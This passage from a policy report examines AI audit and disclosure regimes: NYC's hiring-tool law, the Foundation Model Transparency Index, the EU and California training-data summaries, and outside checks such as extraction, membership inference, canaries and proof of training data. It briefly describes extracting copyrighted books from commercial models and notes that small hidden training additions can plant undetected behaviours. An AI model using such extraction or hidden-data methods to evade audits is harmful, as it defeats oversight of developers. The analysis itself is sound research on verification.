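Employers had a good reason to interpret the law narrowly. Under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid that ratio, but publishing it could give useful evidence to someone suing for discrimination. A discrimination case can cost an employer much more than the city's fines, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year according to *Null Compliance*. Nearly all the posted audits showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them.

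The law did little to make the audits reliable. *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law doesn't clearly define an independent auditor and leaves auditors, software vendors and employers to work out what it means in practice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave much of the audit's design to the auditor, including how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is a particular problem because most employers rent their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can normally inspect the vendor's software and training data.

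Weak enforcement was also to blame, as New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli showed in a December 2025 audit of the city agency responsible for the law. His team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The 17 cases are not proven violations, but they show that officials could have found more potential violations even under a vague law.

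The agency had particular difficulty identifying violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to a summary of the Comptroller's audit posted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It relied on complaints, which applicants are unlikely to file if they don't know an employer is using the software. The agency has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

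Even the published audits were of little use to applicants. The city keeps no central register, so an applicant has to search each employer's website. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the organisation's study with Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the required documents. An applicant who finds a poor ratio still has to decide whether to give up a chance at a job.

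### Restaurant grades that customers could use

In 1998, Los Angeles County made disclosure much easier to use by introducing hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. County inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, with an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants didn't choose or pay their inspectors individually. Diners could read the grade before going in and easily eat somewhere else. Where display was compulsory, they could also easily notice a missing card.

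Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the change in a 2003 paper, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. Cities within the county made display compulsory at different times, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had to display their cards with those that did not. They found that inspection scores rose and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. Scores also improved in cities where display was optional, as the theory of voluntary disclosure predicts when customers can interpret a missing card. Jin and Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%.

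In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined that last result with better data and found no reliable effect on illness. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The researchers found similar declines in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. Higher inspection scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because an inspector can round an 89 up to a 90 to spare a restaurant a B. The grades probably changed how restaurants and diners behaved, but there isn't good evidence that they made people healthier.

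### What carries over to AI developers

A public body could assign auditors to AI developers and pay them from a common fund, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would be harder in AI because there are few frontier developers and few organisations able to examine them. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, and they were largely interchangeable. An auditor assigned to an AI company may also hope for work from it later. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's books. Auditors of AI companies probably need that time too, but a long assignment also gives them time to grow close to the company.

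Back-checks would help with that risk, but they would need a different design. If a country had five frontier audits a year, repeating 20% of them would mean repeating one, which would provide little evidence about the other auditors. A second team could instead recheck a random sample of findings from every audit. If an auditor had verified 200 claims against company records, the second team might repeat 40 of those checks without warning.

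AI products also change faster than factories do. A college could return to the same chimney ten days later and expect a broadly similar reading, but by then an AI developer might have replaced the model or changed its filter. So the developer would have to preserve the version the first team examined, along with its settings and logs. This seems a reasonable condition for any audit, since without it nobody could later investigate a disputed finding.

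The lack of settled standards is harder to fix. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers used the same methods and compared their readings with the same legal limits. Without shared standards, two competent teams could disagree about whether an AI model can help build a weapon, perhaps because one tried harder to draw out its abilities. Back-checks would therefore work better for factual claims, such as whether a filter ran all month, than for judgements about whether the filter was good enough.

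The surgery and self-driving examples are good reasons not to let developers choose which cases count. A regulator might require developers to report the failure rate for a random sample of all requests in a given week, so that they couldn't leave out the difficult ones. The regulator would also need to define failure and update the definition as the products changed, although frequent updates would make it harder to compare years.

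A missing report is easier to interpret when few companies are involved. New York City would have had to question thousands of employers about their hiring practices, but an AI regulator could write to every company that might have crossed the computing threshold and require it to declare whether it was covered, and why. The regulator could then tell whether a company that filed no report was required to file one, and it could punish false declarations.

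Public pressure on AI developers would probably be weaker than it was on restaurants, because many of the people at risk from a dangerous model are not its customers. Regulators would have to act on bad findings themselves, as regulators in Gujarat did with the worst polluters.

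## What developers publish about their models and training data

Auditors and regulators can only check what developers have put on record, and until 2025 almost no law specified what developers had to disclose. The fullest account of what they chose to publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a mostly academic team has compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, so the term covers frontier models and many smaller ones. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

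The team scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The scores are therefore a baseline from before AB 2013, SB 53 and the EU's disclosure duties applied.

### How the index works

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, including data, labour, computing power and money. One, for example, is whether the developer names its five largest sources of licensed data. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the developer enforces its rules.

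The team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to report on themselves. The researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 89% of them. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

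Scores partly reflect how much effort a company put into the exercise. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't, partly because they could publish new facts in those reports. The gap was much smaller, 4.6 points to 3.5, on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as whether anyone can download the model.

A company earns a point by disclosing something that meets the indicator's definition. The researchers did not test whether the disclosures were true, and a company that disclosed very low pay for its data workers could earn the same point as one that disclosed generous pay. The team also gives a point when a developer says that it lacks a fact and names the supplier that has it, and generally when a contract forbids disclosure. IBM's score of 95 does not show that a frontier developer could easily do the same, because IBM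 put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, which is tiny by frontier standards.

### What companies keep to themselves

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and so want to know more about it. This fits the theory that firms disclose what their buyers will pay to know, although Amazon, which the researchers put in the same category, scored only 39. The other large American developers were close to it, with 46 for Anthropic, 41 for Google, 35 for OpenAI and 31 for Meta. (The paper also prints 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only the higher figures fit its average.)

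Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points. Eight of the 13 companies earned none and did not reveal even the size of the data. Only IBM named its licensed sources, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Companies earned 25% of the points for disclosing how people use their models and 26% for disclosing computing power.

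Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation the final training run used. As a result, outsiders usually can't tell from public documents whether a model exceeds the training compute threshold that some laws use to define a frontier model.

Companies had reasons to withhold information. Google told the index team that exact compute figures, combined with other facts, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. The risk of lawsuits also discourages disclosure, since a list of training data would help identify people who could sue. Anthropic has settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

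The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this is poor evidence that the industry became that much more secretive. Only 9 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several others stricter. In 2024 a developer could earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", while in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for. The companies and models also changed. Mistral fell from 55 to 18 partly because its 2025 flagship, unlike its 2024 one, was not free to download.

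Individual answers are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs described its training data as "a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens" (tokens are the word fragments that models process), but it gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, which it had previously identified as Microsoft Azure. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025, while IBM and Writer scored much higher.

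### The European form and the Californian list

Two laws now require AI companies to disclose information about their training data, the subject they say least about. One is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content (Article 53(1)(d)). The European Commission's AI Office issued a six-page form for the summary in July 2025.

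The first part of the form identifies the provider, any authorised representative in the EU, the model, and any earlier model the provider built it on. The provider also states which kinds of data it used (text, images, audio, video), roughly how much of each, when it last collected data, and which languages the data covers.

The second part sorts the data by origin:

- **Public datasets.** The provider names the large ones and describes the rest in general terms.
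- **Private datasets.** The provider says whether it licensed data from rights holders, and names or describes datasets from other third parties. It doesn't have to name the rights holders, so a deal with a newspaper can stay secret.
- **Scraped data.** The provider names its crawlers (the programs that copy web pages), says when and how they ran, and lists the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
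- **User data.** The provider says whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other services.
- **Synthetic data.** The provider says whether it trained on the output of other AI models, and names those that are on the market.
- **Other data.** The provider describes anything that doesn't fit the earlier headings.

The third part covers how the provider processed the data, including how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out.

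California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites, but it provides no standard form. The summary must cover twelve items. Five describe the data: its sources or owners, how it serves the system's purpose, the number of data points (which can be a range), their types, and any cleaning or processing. Two cover when the developer collected the data and when it first used it. The other five are close to yes-or-no questions: whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether the data includes personal information, whether it includes aggregate consumer information, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

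The bill became vaguer as it moved through the legislature. According to Shen and colleagues, an early version required "a description" of the datasets. After companies objected that this would expose trade secrets, legislators changed the wording to "a high-level summary" and allowed ranges instead of exact counts.

Unlike the European form, AB 2013 requires developers to say directly whether their data includes copyrighted material. But nearly every large model's training data does, so most copyright owners learn little from a "yes", and the European form's list of domains is more useful to them.

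### What developers have actually posted

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all posted documents under AB 2013. OpenAI says its sources include "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", along with data from users, human trainers and synthetic generation. Google posted one short statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini. In it, Google acknowledges that the datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Shen and colleagues judge Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three, but conclude that none is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

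In Europe, hardly any developers had published a summary of their training content by early 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched developers' websites, model repositories and technical reports in January. They found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They did find four labelled summaries, all from smaller developers or public projects, and a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the official form but didn't claim to be one.

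The researchers broke the form down into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gave a contact address. They scored each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and gave important checks more weight. They averaged the results into a transparency score, which measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, which measured whether people could find and understand it.

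| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 93%, A | 97%, A+ | Some irrelevant detail |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash, Poland) | 88%, B+ | 71%, C+ | Sends readers to outside papers for its public datasets |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87%, B+ | 95%, A | No contact details for the company itself |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 83%, B+ | 86%, B+ | A missing field on synthetic data; hard to save a copy |
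| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33%, D | 25%, F | Whole sections missing, including user data |

A developer can fill in a disclosure field without answering the question. Where Microsoft's document asks whether the company used public data to train the model, the entry reads, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bielik's summary, by contrast, lists Polish and EU legal and administrative texts among its data sources, along with the Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland.

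An A doesn't show that the developer described its data truthfully, because the researchers worked only from the documents. They also dropped fields that didn't apply. The form requires little about licensed data, and Bria says it trained on nothing else, so it earned full marks in several sections without having to reveal much. One researcher scored each summary and a second reviewed the scores, which is a weaker check than having both score it separately. The study is good evidence that small developers can complete the form, but it can't show how a frontier developer would complete it.

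### How disclosure changes from one release to the next

A developer that documents one model well may not do the same for its successor. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined documents for 41 freely downloadable models or groups of models from 17 families. They applied the same 24 indicators to all of them, taken from the Transparency Index and limited to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The index's own scores are hard to compare across years because its criteria change, and using a fixed set of indicators avoids this problem.

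Across 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same model family, scores fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Later releases lost credit on 38 indicators and gained it on 28. Overall disclosure declined only slightly, by less than half a point per comparison, but a developer's earlier openness did not reliably predict what it would publish next. DeepSeek's score, for example, fell from 6 to 3 over six releases.

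Meta's 2023 report on the first Llama model named each data source and its share of the training mix, including 4.5% from Wikipedia and 2% from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Later Llama reports gave only broad descriptions or categories. The Llama 3.1 report explained much more about how Meta cleaned its data, which raised the score from 6 to 8, but it still left out the named sources that a website owner would find more useful.

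A model's total score can stay the same even when its developer's disclosures change. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from a family of fully open models, both scored 17, but the later release lost three disclosures and gained three others. Islam and Zaman recommend that developers state with each release which earlier descriptions still apply. This would take little work, and readers could tell whether a method was unchanged or the developer had stopped describing it.

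The study has limits. ChatGPT did the first round of coding. Both researchers then checked every entry, but the second checker could see the first one's decisions. A lost point means only that the documents for the later model didn't meet the definition, not that the developer withdrew anything. The sample excludes models that nobody outside the company can download, so it leaves out the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

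Users have also moved towards less documented models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models that disclosed available training data received 79% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. This is partly because people wanted different models. The popular ones before late 2022 were mostly small tools for sorting and searching text and images, about a seventeenth of the size of those downloaded in 2025. But the drop also suggests that poor documentation doesn't put many users off.

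### The three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on training data rest on three fallacies. Two of Shen's co-authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the Transparency Index, so the criticism comes from people who want disclosure to succeed.

The first fallacy is a "specification gap" between what lawmakers want and what they require. The least demanding form of disclosure is describing the data and how the developer obtained it. More demanding forms are saying whether a particular document is in the training set, providing a sample of the data, and giving access to all of it. AB 2013 and the European summary rule require only a description. That is enough for a customer who wants to avoid models trained on personal data. But a photographer who wants to know whether a developer copied her pictures needs an answer about those pictures, and an auditor checking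 whether medical data represents older patients needs a large random sample.

A description of training data can be a starting point for getting access to the data itself. If a photographer finds her website on the European form's list of heavily scraped domains, she has better grounds for asking a court to let her inspect the data, as authors suing OpenAI were allowed to do. Disclosures under AB 2013 are much less useful for this, because OpenAI could list its sources without naming a single website.

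The second is the "enforcement gap". Shen and colleagues point to American nutrition labels, which advocates of AI disclosure often cite as a model. When the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. California's attorney general could sue under the state's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure itself, and could not collect penalties.

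A developer may therefore find it safer to break the disclosure law than to comply fully. A company that admitted to using pirated books could face a claim as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which equals the penalties for 600,000 violations at $2,500 each. A company that wrote "publicly available data" instead would risk very little.

Shen and colleagues recommend raising the penalties and putting an agency in charge. A company's statements also go on record, so if a lawsuit or a whistleblower later shows that one was false, the company has a second problem besides the original one. This risk deters only companies that make definite claims, because vague phrases such as "may include" are hard to prove false.

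The third fallacy is the "impact gap," which means that accurate, well-enforced disclosure may still change nothing. Few consumers could follow a full account of a training set. Those who could may have no better alternative, because most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to get into trouble for declaring too much than too little. Google's statement that its data may include copyrighted material has a similar effect, because it covers any copyrighted work without identifying one.

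Disclosure can work even if consumers don't read it, because journalists, researchers and lawyers can read technical documents on everyone else's behalf. Shen and colleagues want laws designed for these readers. The Transparency Index offers some evidence that asking specific questions can change what companies publish. In its 2024 edition, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, 8 of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, which an earlier study had found most American companies did not discuss. Some of these gains did not last, which is a reason to put the questions into law. This evidence suggests that a law works better when it requires specific facts, such as a crawler's name or a list of domains, than when it requires a summary and lets the company choose the level of detail.

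### The challenge to AB 2013 and enforcement in Europe

xAI sued California in federal court at the end of 2025 to block AB 2013. It bases its trade-secret claim on the Fifth Amendment and its free-speech claim on the First. The complaint calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap to xAI's methods. It also argues that the state hasn't explained how consumers would use the information, so that rivals would be the real beneficiaries. This is close to the specification gap, although Shen and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion and want more useful disclosures.

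The suit did not stop the law from taking effect on 1 January 2026, and xAI's competitors have since posted their summaries. Those summaries make xAI's trade-secret claim harder to believe, though its strength depends largely on what "high-level summary" means. If OpenAI's few general sentences are enough, xAI could comply without revealing anything a rival didn't already know. If the law requires much more, xAI has a stronger case, but OpenAI and Google may be breaking the law.

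The European duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not penalise anyone for a missing summary until 2 August 2026, so the large developers that had published nothing in January faced no immediate penalty. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv at the time that they were still working out what the rules required. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, a far more serious threat than California's. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, so some older ones may go out of use before their developers have to describe the training data.

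### What readers could do with a summary

A copyright holder would get the most from the European form. A newspaper could look for its domain in the list, check its server logs for the named crawlers, and compare the dates with the day it opted out. If a crawler kept visiting after that day, the newspaper would have some evidence for a legal claim. A novelist whose book circulates on hundreds of small pirate sites would probably find nothing, because those sites may all fall outside the top 10%. If courts decide that training on copyrighted work is lawful, even a perfect summary won't help either of them get paid.

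People whose personal data may be in a training set could use the section on user data. Someone who learned that a company trains on chatbot conversations could opt out where the company allows it, or use their rights of access and objection under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. But no summary would tell them whether their own name or messages were included. Deleting an account may not remove their data from the training set. Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI don't say in their privacy policies whether or how they remove a user's data from their training data on request.

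Safety researchers would most like to know whether the test questions were in a model's training data, since a model that has memorised the answers will look more capable than it is. Neither law requires developers to report this overlap. None of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed it adequately, and none of the 41 entries in Islam and Zaman's study met the full requirement. Collection dates are a partial substitute, because a test written after the developer stopped collecting data can't be in the training set. Naming the models that produced synthetic data also helps, because researchers can check whether the new model has inherited any of their known flaws. All of this assumes the summary is true, which is difficult to test from outside the company.

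## Whether a training-data disclosure can be checked from outside

An outsider can sometimes prove that a developer trained a model on a particular text, but can almost never prove that it didn't. If a chatbot recites ten pages of a novel from a short prompt, those pages were almost certainly in its training data, so a developer that falsely denies using the novel might get caught. If the chatbot can't recite them, they may have been there anyway, because even determined attempts recover only some of the text a model trained on. An honest developer therefore can't clear itself by letting people query its model.

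### Making a model reproduce a text

The most convincing evidence comes from extraction, prompting a model until it reproduces a text from its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports attempts on four commercial models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers recovered at least 94% of each of four books nearly word for word, and two of those books were still in copyright. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. However, a low figure doesn't show that a book was missing from the training data.

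Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, set out when extracting a text from a model counts as proof that the model was trained on it. The output should be long (at least two or three sentences) and hard to guess, and the prompt shouldn't supply it. A plot summary is much weaker evidence. Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but the summaries could have come from Wikipedia articles about them. Even a long recitation doesn't show where the developer got the text, which could have come from a purchased copy, a pirate site or long quotations in reviews.

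### Measuring how predictable a text is

Membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a given text, can work even when the model doesn't reproduce the text. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and training on a text raises those probabilities slightly. Researchers average the log probabilities over the whole text to get a score. Predictable text scores high whether or not the model was trained on it, so stronger tests subtract the score that the same text gets from a reference model, a similar model whose training data did not include it.

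The usual measure of a test is its AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data (a member) scores higher than a random text from outside it (a non-member). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that researchers should instead report how many members a test identifies while wrongly flagging almost no non-members. A court would care more about that figure, because a test can rank texts fairly well on average and still identify none of them with confidence.

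*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that some early tests on language models had AUCs of about 0.8. But these tests used older texts as members and newer ones as non-members. In WikiMIA, for example, the members were Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and the non-members were pages from after 2023. Anyone can tell, without testing a model, that a page about a 2023 referendum is new. *SoK* (2024), a review of this research, found strong differences of this kind between members and non-members in six datasets, using a simple program that only counted words and did not use the language model.

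Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, removed most of these differences. They took members from the published training data of OLMo 2 and matched them with non-members of similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar date and quality. The best of 18 tests reached an AUC of only 0.68. Without the matching, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, some rising and others falling. A poorly matched comparison can therefore hide real evidence as well as create false evidence.

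Tests that use more compute don't do much better. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models, with up to a billion parameters, to run one of the strongest known methods. Its AUC stayed below 0.7 on models trained on their data only once, as is common in large training runs. For one small model, training twice on half the data raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two possible reasons for such weak results. A single pass through a huge dataset may leave little trace of any one text, and texts outside the dataset often share many phrases with those inside it.

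Shi and colleagues found an important exception for purpose-built maths problems, such as those in the GSM8K collection of school-level questions. On these problems, the more effective tests had an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 on other data. This is encouraging for researchers who suspect that a model was trained on the questions in a safety or ability test, but they would still need the model's token probabilities, which a developer can decline to provide.

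### How often a positive result is right

Suppose a test correctly flags 30% of the articles that were in a model's training data and wrongly flags 1% of those that weren't, and a publisher runs it on 10,000 of its articles. If the developer trained on 5% of them, the test correctly flags 150 of the 500 it used and wrongly flags 95 of the other 9,500, so about 61% of the flags are right. If the developer trained on only 0.5%, the same test produces 15 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, so only about 13% are right and most of the publisher's accusations would be false.

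A negative result is even less informative. In the 5% case, 350 of the 9,755 unflagged articles are members, so an unflagged article has a 3.6% chance of being in the training data, compared with 5% before the test.

Real tests on single texts can do much worse than this example. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment on a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of its original training with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced a small part with new documents. To choose the new documents, they formed 7,814 pairs of similar length, type and difficulty, then randomly picked one document from each pair. The original model was a nearly ideal reference because its training differed only in those replacements. An outsider testing a commercial model would not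 have such a reference.

Appearing once in the training data raised the probability of a document's tokens by about 2% on average, compared with its partner, which was left out. This effect was clear across thousands of pairs, but it was rarely enough to identify a particular document. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of documents outside the training data, the test caught only 3.8% of those in it. If half of all candidates were in the training data, 79% of the test's flags would be correct. That share would fall to 17% if 5% of candidates were in the training data, and to under 1% if 0.2% were.

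Some kinds of text were easier to identify. With a separate threshold for posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the test detected 52% of the posts that were in the training data. It also detected repeated text more often, identifying 6% of scientific papers that appeared once in the training data and 79% of those that appeared eight times, although the second figure is based on only about 100 pairs. A bestseller with many copies online is therefore probably much easier to trace than a local newspaper report.

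Zhang and colleagues make the more basic objection that nobody outside the company can know a test's false-positive rate for a commercial model. To measure it, outsiders would have to retrain the model many times without the disputed text and count how often the test still flagged it, but they don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the computation. Running the test on other texts is a poor substitute, because those texts may differ from the disputed one in ways that affect the score. In the publisher's example, if the true false-positive rate were 3% instead of 1%, the share of correct flags in the 5% case would fall from 61% to 34%.

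### Testing a collection, or planting a marker

A publisher that wants to know whether a developer used its archive can test many articles together. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the average gap between an inserted document and its partner was 0.022 on the log-probability scale, but the gaps had a standard deviation of 0.031, so a single pair is weak evidence. Averaging over 13 pairs divides this noise by the square root of 13, to about 0.009, so the average gap is about two and a half times the noise. Thirteen pairs were enough to detect the insertions 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With a less suitable reference, an earlier published version of the same model, the researchers needed 87 pairs.

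Outside checks are difficult mainly because comparable texts that the developer didn't use are hard to find. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that testing a collection requires examples labelled as members (texts in the training data) and non-members, plus a separate set for choosing the threshold. A newspaper could try its unpublished drafts as non-members, but drafts are less polished than finished articles. Zhang and colleagues also point out that other websites may quote the finished article. A model could learn the article's wording from those sites even if the developer never used the newspaper's page.

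Testing more articles doesn't solve this problem. Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on scientific papers also made other scientific papers more predictable, by 0.042 on the same scale. Training on a particular paper made that paper more predictable by only a further 0.023. A publisher without closely comparable articles known to be outside the training data could therefore mistake the effect of training on similar writing for proof that the developer used its articles.

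Planting a random marker, known as a canary, avoids the need for matching texts. A newspaper could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random and hide it in an article's web code. After a developer releases a model, the newspaper ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability the model assigns them. If the developer didn't use the article, the planted string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top 10 is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*N*, where *N* is the number of strings and *k* is the number of top places that count as a match. This calculation requires no knowledge of the other training data, but it assumes that the string doesn't influence what other people write, so the string should be meaningless and hidden from readers.

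Canary strings don't help with articles that a developer has already collected, and the developer's cleaning software may remove the strings. A string that appears only once may also affect the model too little to be detected, so a publisher would want to repeat it or combine the results from many different strings.

A watermark spreads the marker through the text itself. The writer uses software that slightly favours a secret, randomly chosen part of the vocabulary, and later checks whether the model favours the same words. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this preference when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. One newspaper could expect to contribute a far smaller share of a frontier model's training text.

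### What a cooperating developer could prove

None of these methods can show that a developer's list of sources is complete. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a procedure called proof of training data, meant to let a willing developer convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular model.

1. **Commit to the data.** The developer computes a hash of every item, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the item. It combines the hashes into a number that determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later swaps one document for another, the number changes and the new order no longer fits the training records.
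2. **Save checkpoints.** The developer keeps copies of the weights at regular intervals, as large training runs normally do already.
3. **Look for recent traces.** A model fits the data it has just trained on unusually well, and this effect then fades. The auditor samples about 1% of the data and checks that each checkpoint fits the batch that supposedly came just before it.
4. **Retrain selected parts.** The auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the weights. They won't match exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance.

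The first three steps would add about 1.3% to the computing cost of training, or $1.3 million for a run with $100 million in computing costs. Retraining costs extra, depending on how much of the run the auditor repeats. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed a broader scheme for checking large training runs.

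Choi and colleagues tried to fool their own procedure, mostly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The checks detected a record that spliced together two training runs, another that included invented checkpoints, and a developer's false claim to have used data that it had left out.

The main weakness is that small secret additions can go undetected. The auditor can't look for traces of a document without knowing that it exists. A large addition changes the weights by a suspicious amount, but a modest one in a few places may not. Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments, the developer hides extra data in 5 of them, and the auditor retrains 20 at random. The auditor has about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the five. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or a small amount of data that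 plants a hidden behaviour.

The procedure also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at tasks, because the developer can't commit to data that doesn't exist yet. The auditor needs suitable hardware and access to the company's data, weights and code. Cryptography could in principle let the company keep these secret, but Choi and colleagues judged such methods far too slow in 2023. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 design for zero-knowledge proofs of training, which let someone verify a claim without seeing the data behind it, but still list cryptographic checks as a topic for research.

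Depositing the hashes with a regulator on the day of a model's release would be useful even without the other steps. If a court later demanded the training data, the developer couldn't secretly remove embarrassing files, because the remaining data would no longer match the hashes. The hashes wouldn't show that the hashed dataset was complete, but they would commit the developer to an account of its data before it knew which parts someone would dispute.

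### Synthetic, licensed, private and filtered data

Synthetic data can hide the origin of a text. If a developer has another model rewrite a novel and then trains on the new version, the original sentences may not appear in the dataset. A hash would cover only the rewritten text. Shen and colleagues note that AI companies could watermark their models' outputs to find out whether competitors train on them. A novelist can't rely on this, because she doesn't control the model that did the rewriting.

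Disputes over licensed data are usually about permission. A developer might license a newspaper's archive after scraping the same articles years earlier, and a model trained on either copy would look much the same. Confidential contracts make it harder for outsiders to tell which copy the developer used. An auditor with access to the contracts could compare their dates and terms with the training files.

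People who want to know whether a company trained on their chatbot conversations can test whether the model reproduces text from them that appears nowhere else, such as a random string typed in as a canary. If it doesn't, the company may still have used the conversation, since text that appears only once leaves a weak trace. The company's own records are a much better source. An auditor could compare the accounts in the training files with the list of users who had opted out.

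Claims about filtering are the hardest to test from outside, because they are claims that something is absent. Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer that removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. Its model would still predict the text of the first book better than that of an identical book about a boy named Leo Osborne, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from reviews and fan pages. A membership test could therefore wrongly indicate that a model was trained on text the developer had removed, as it claimed.

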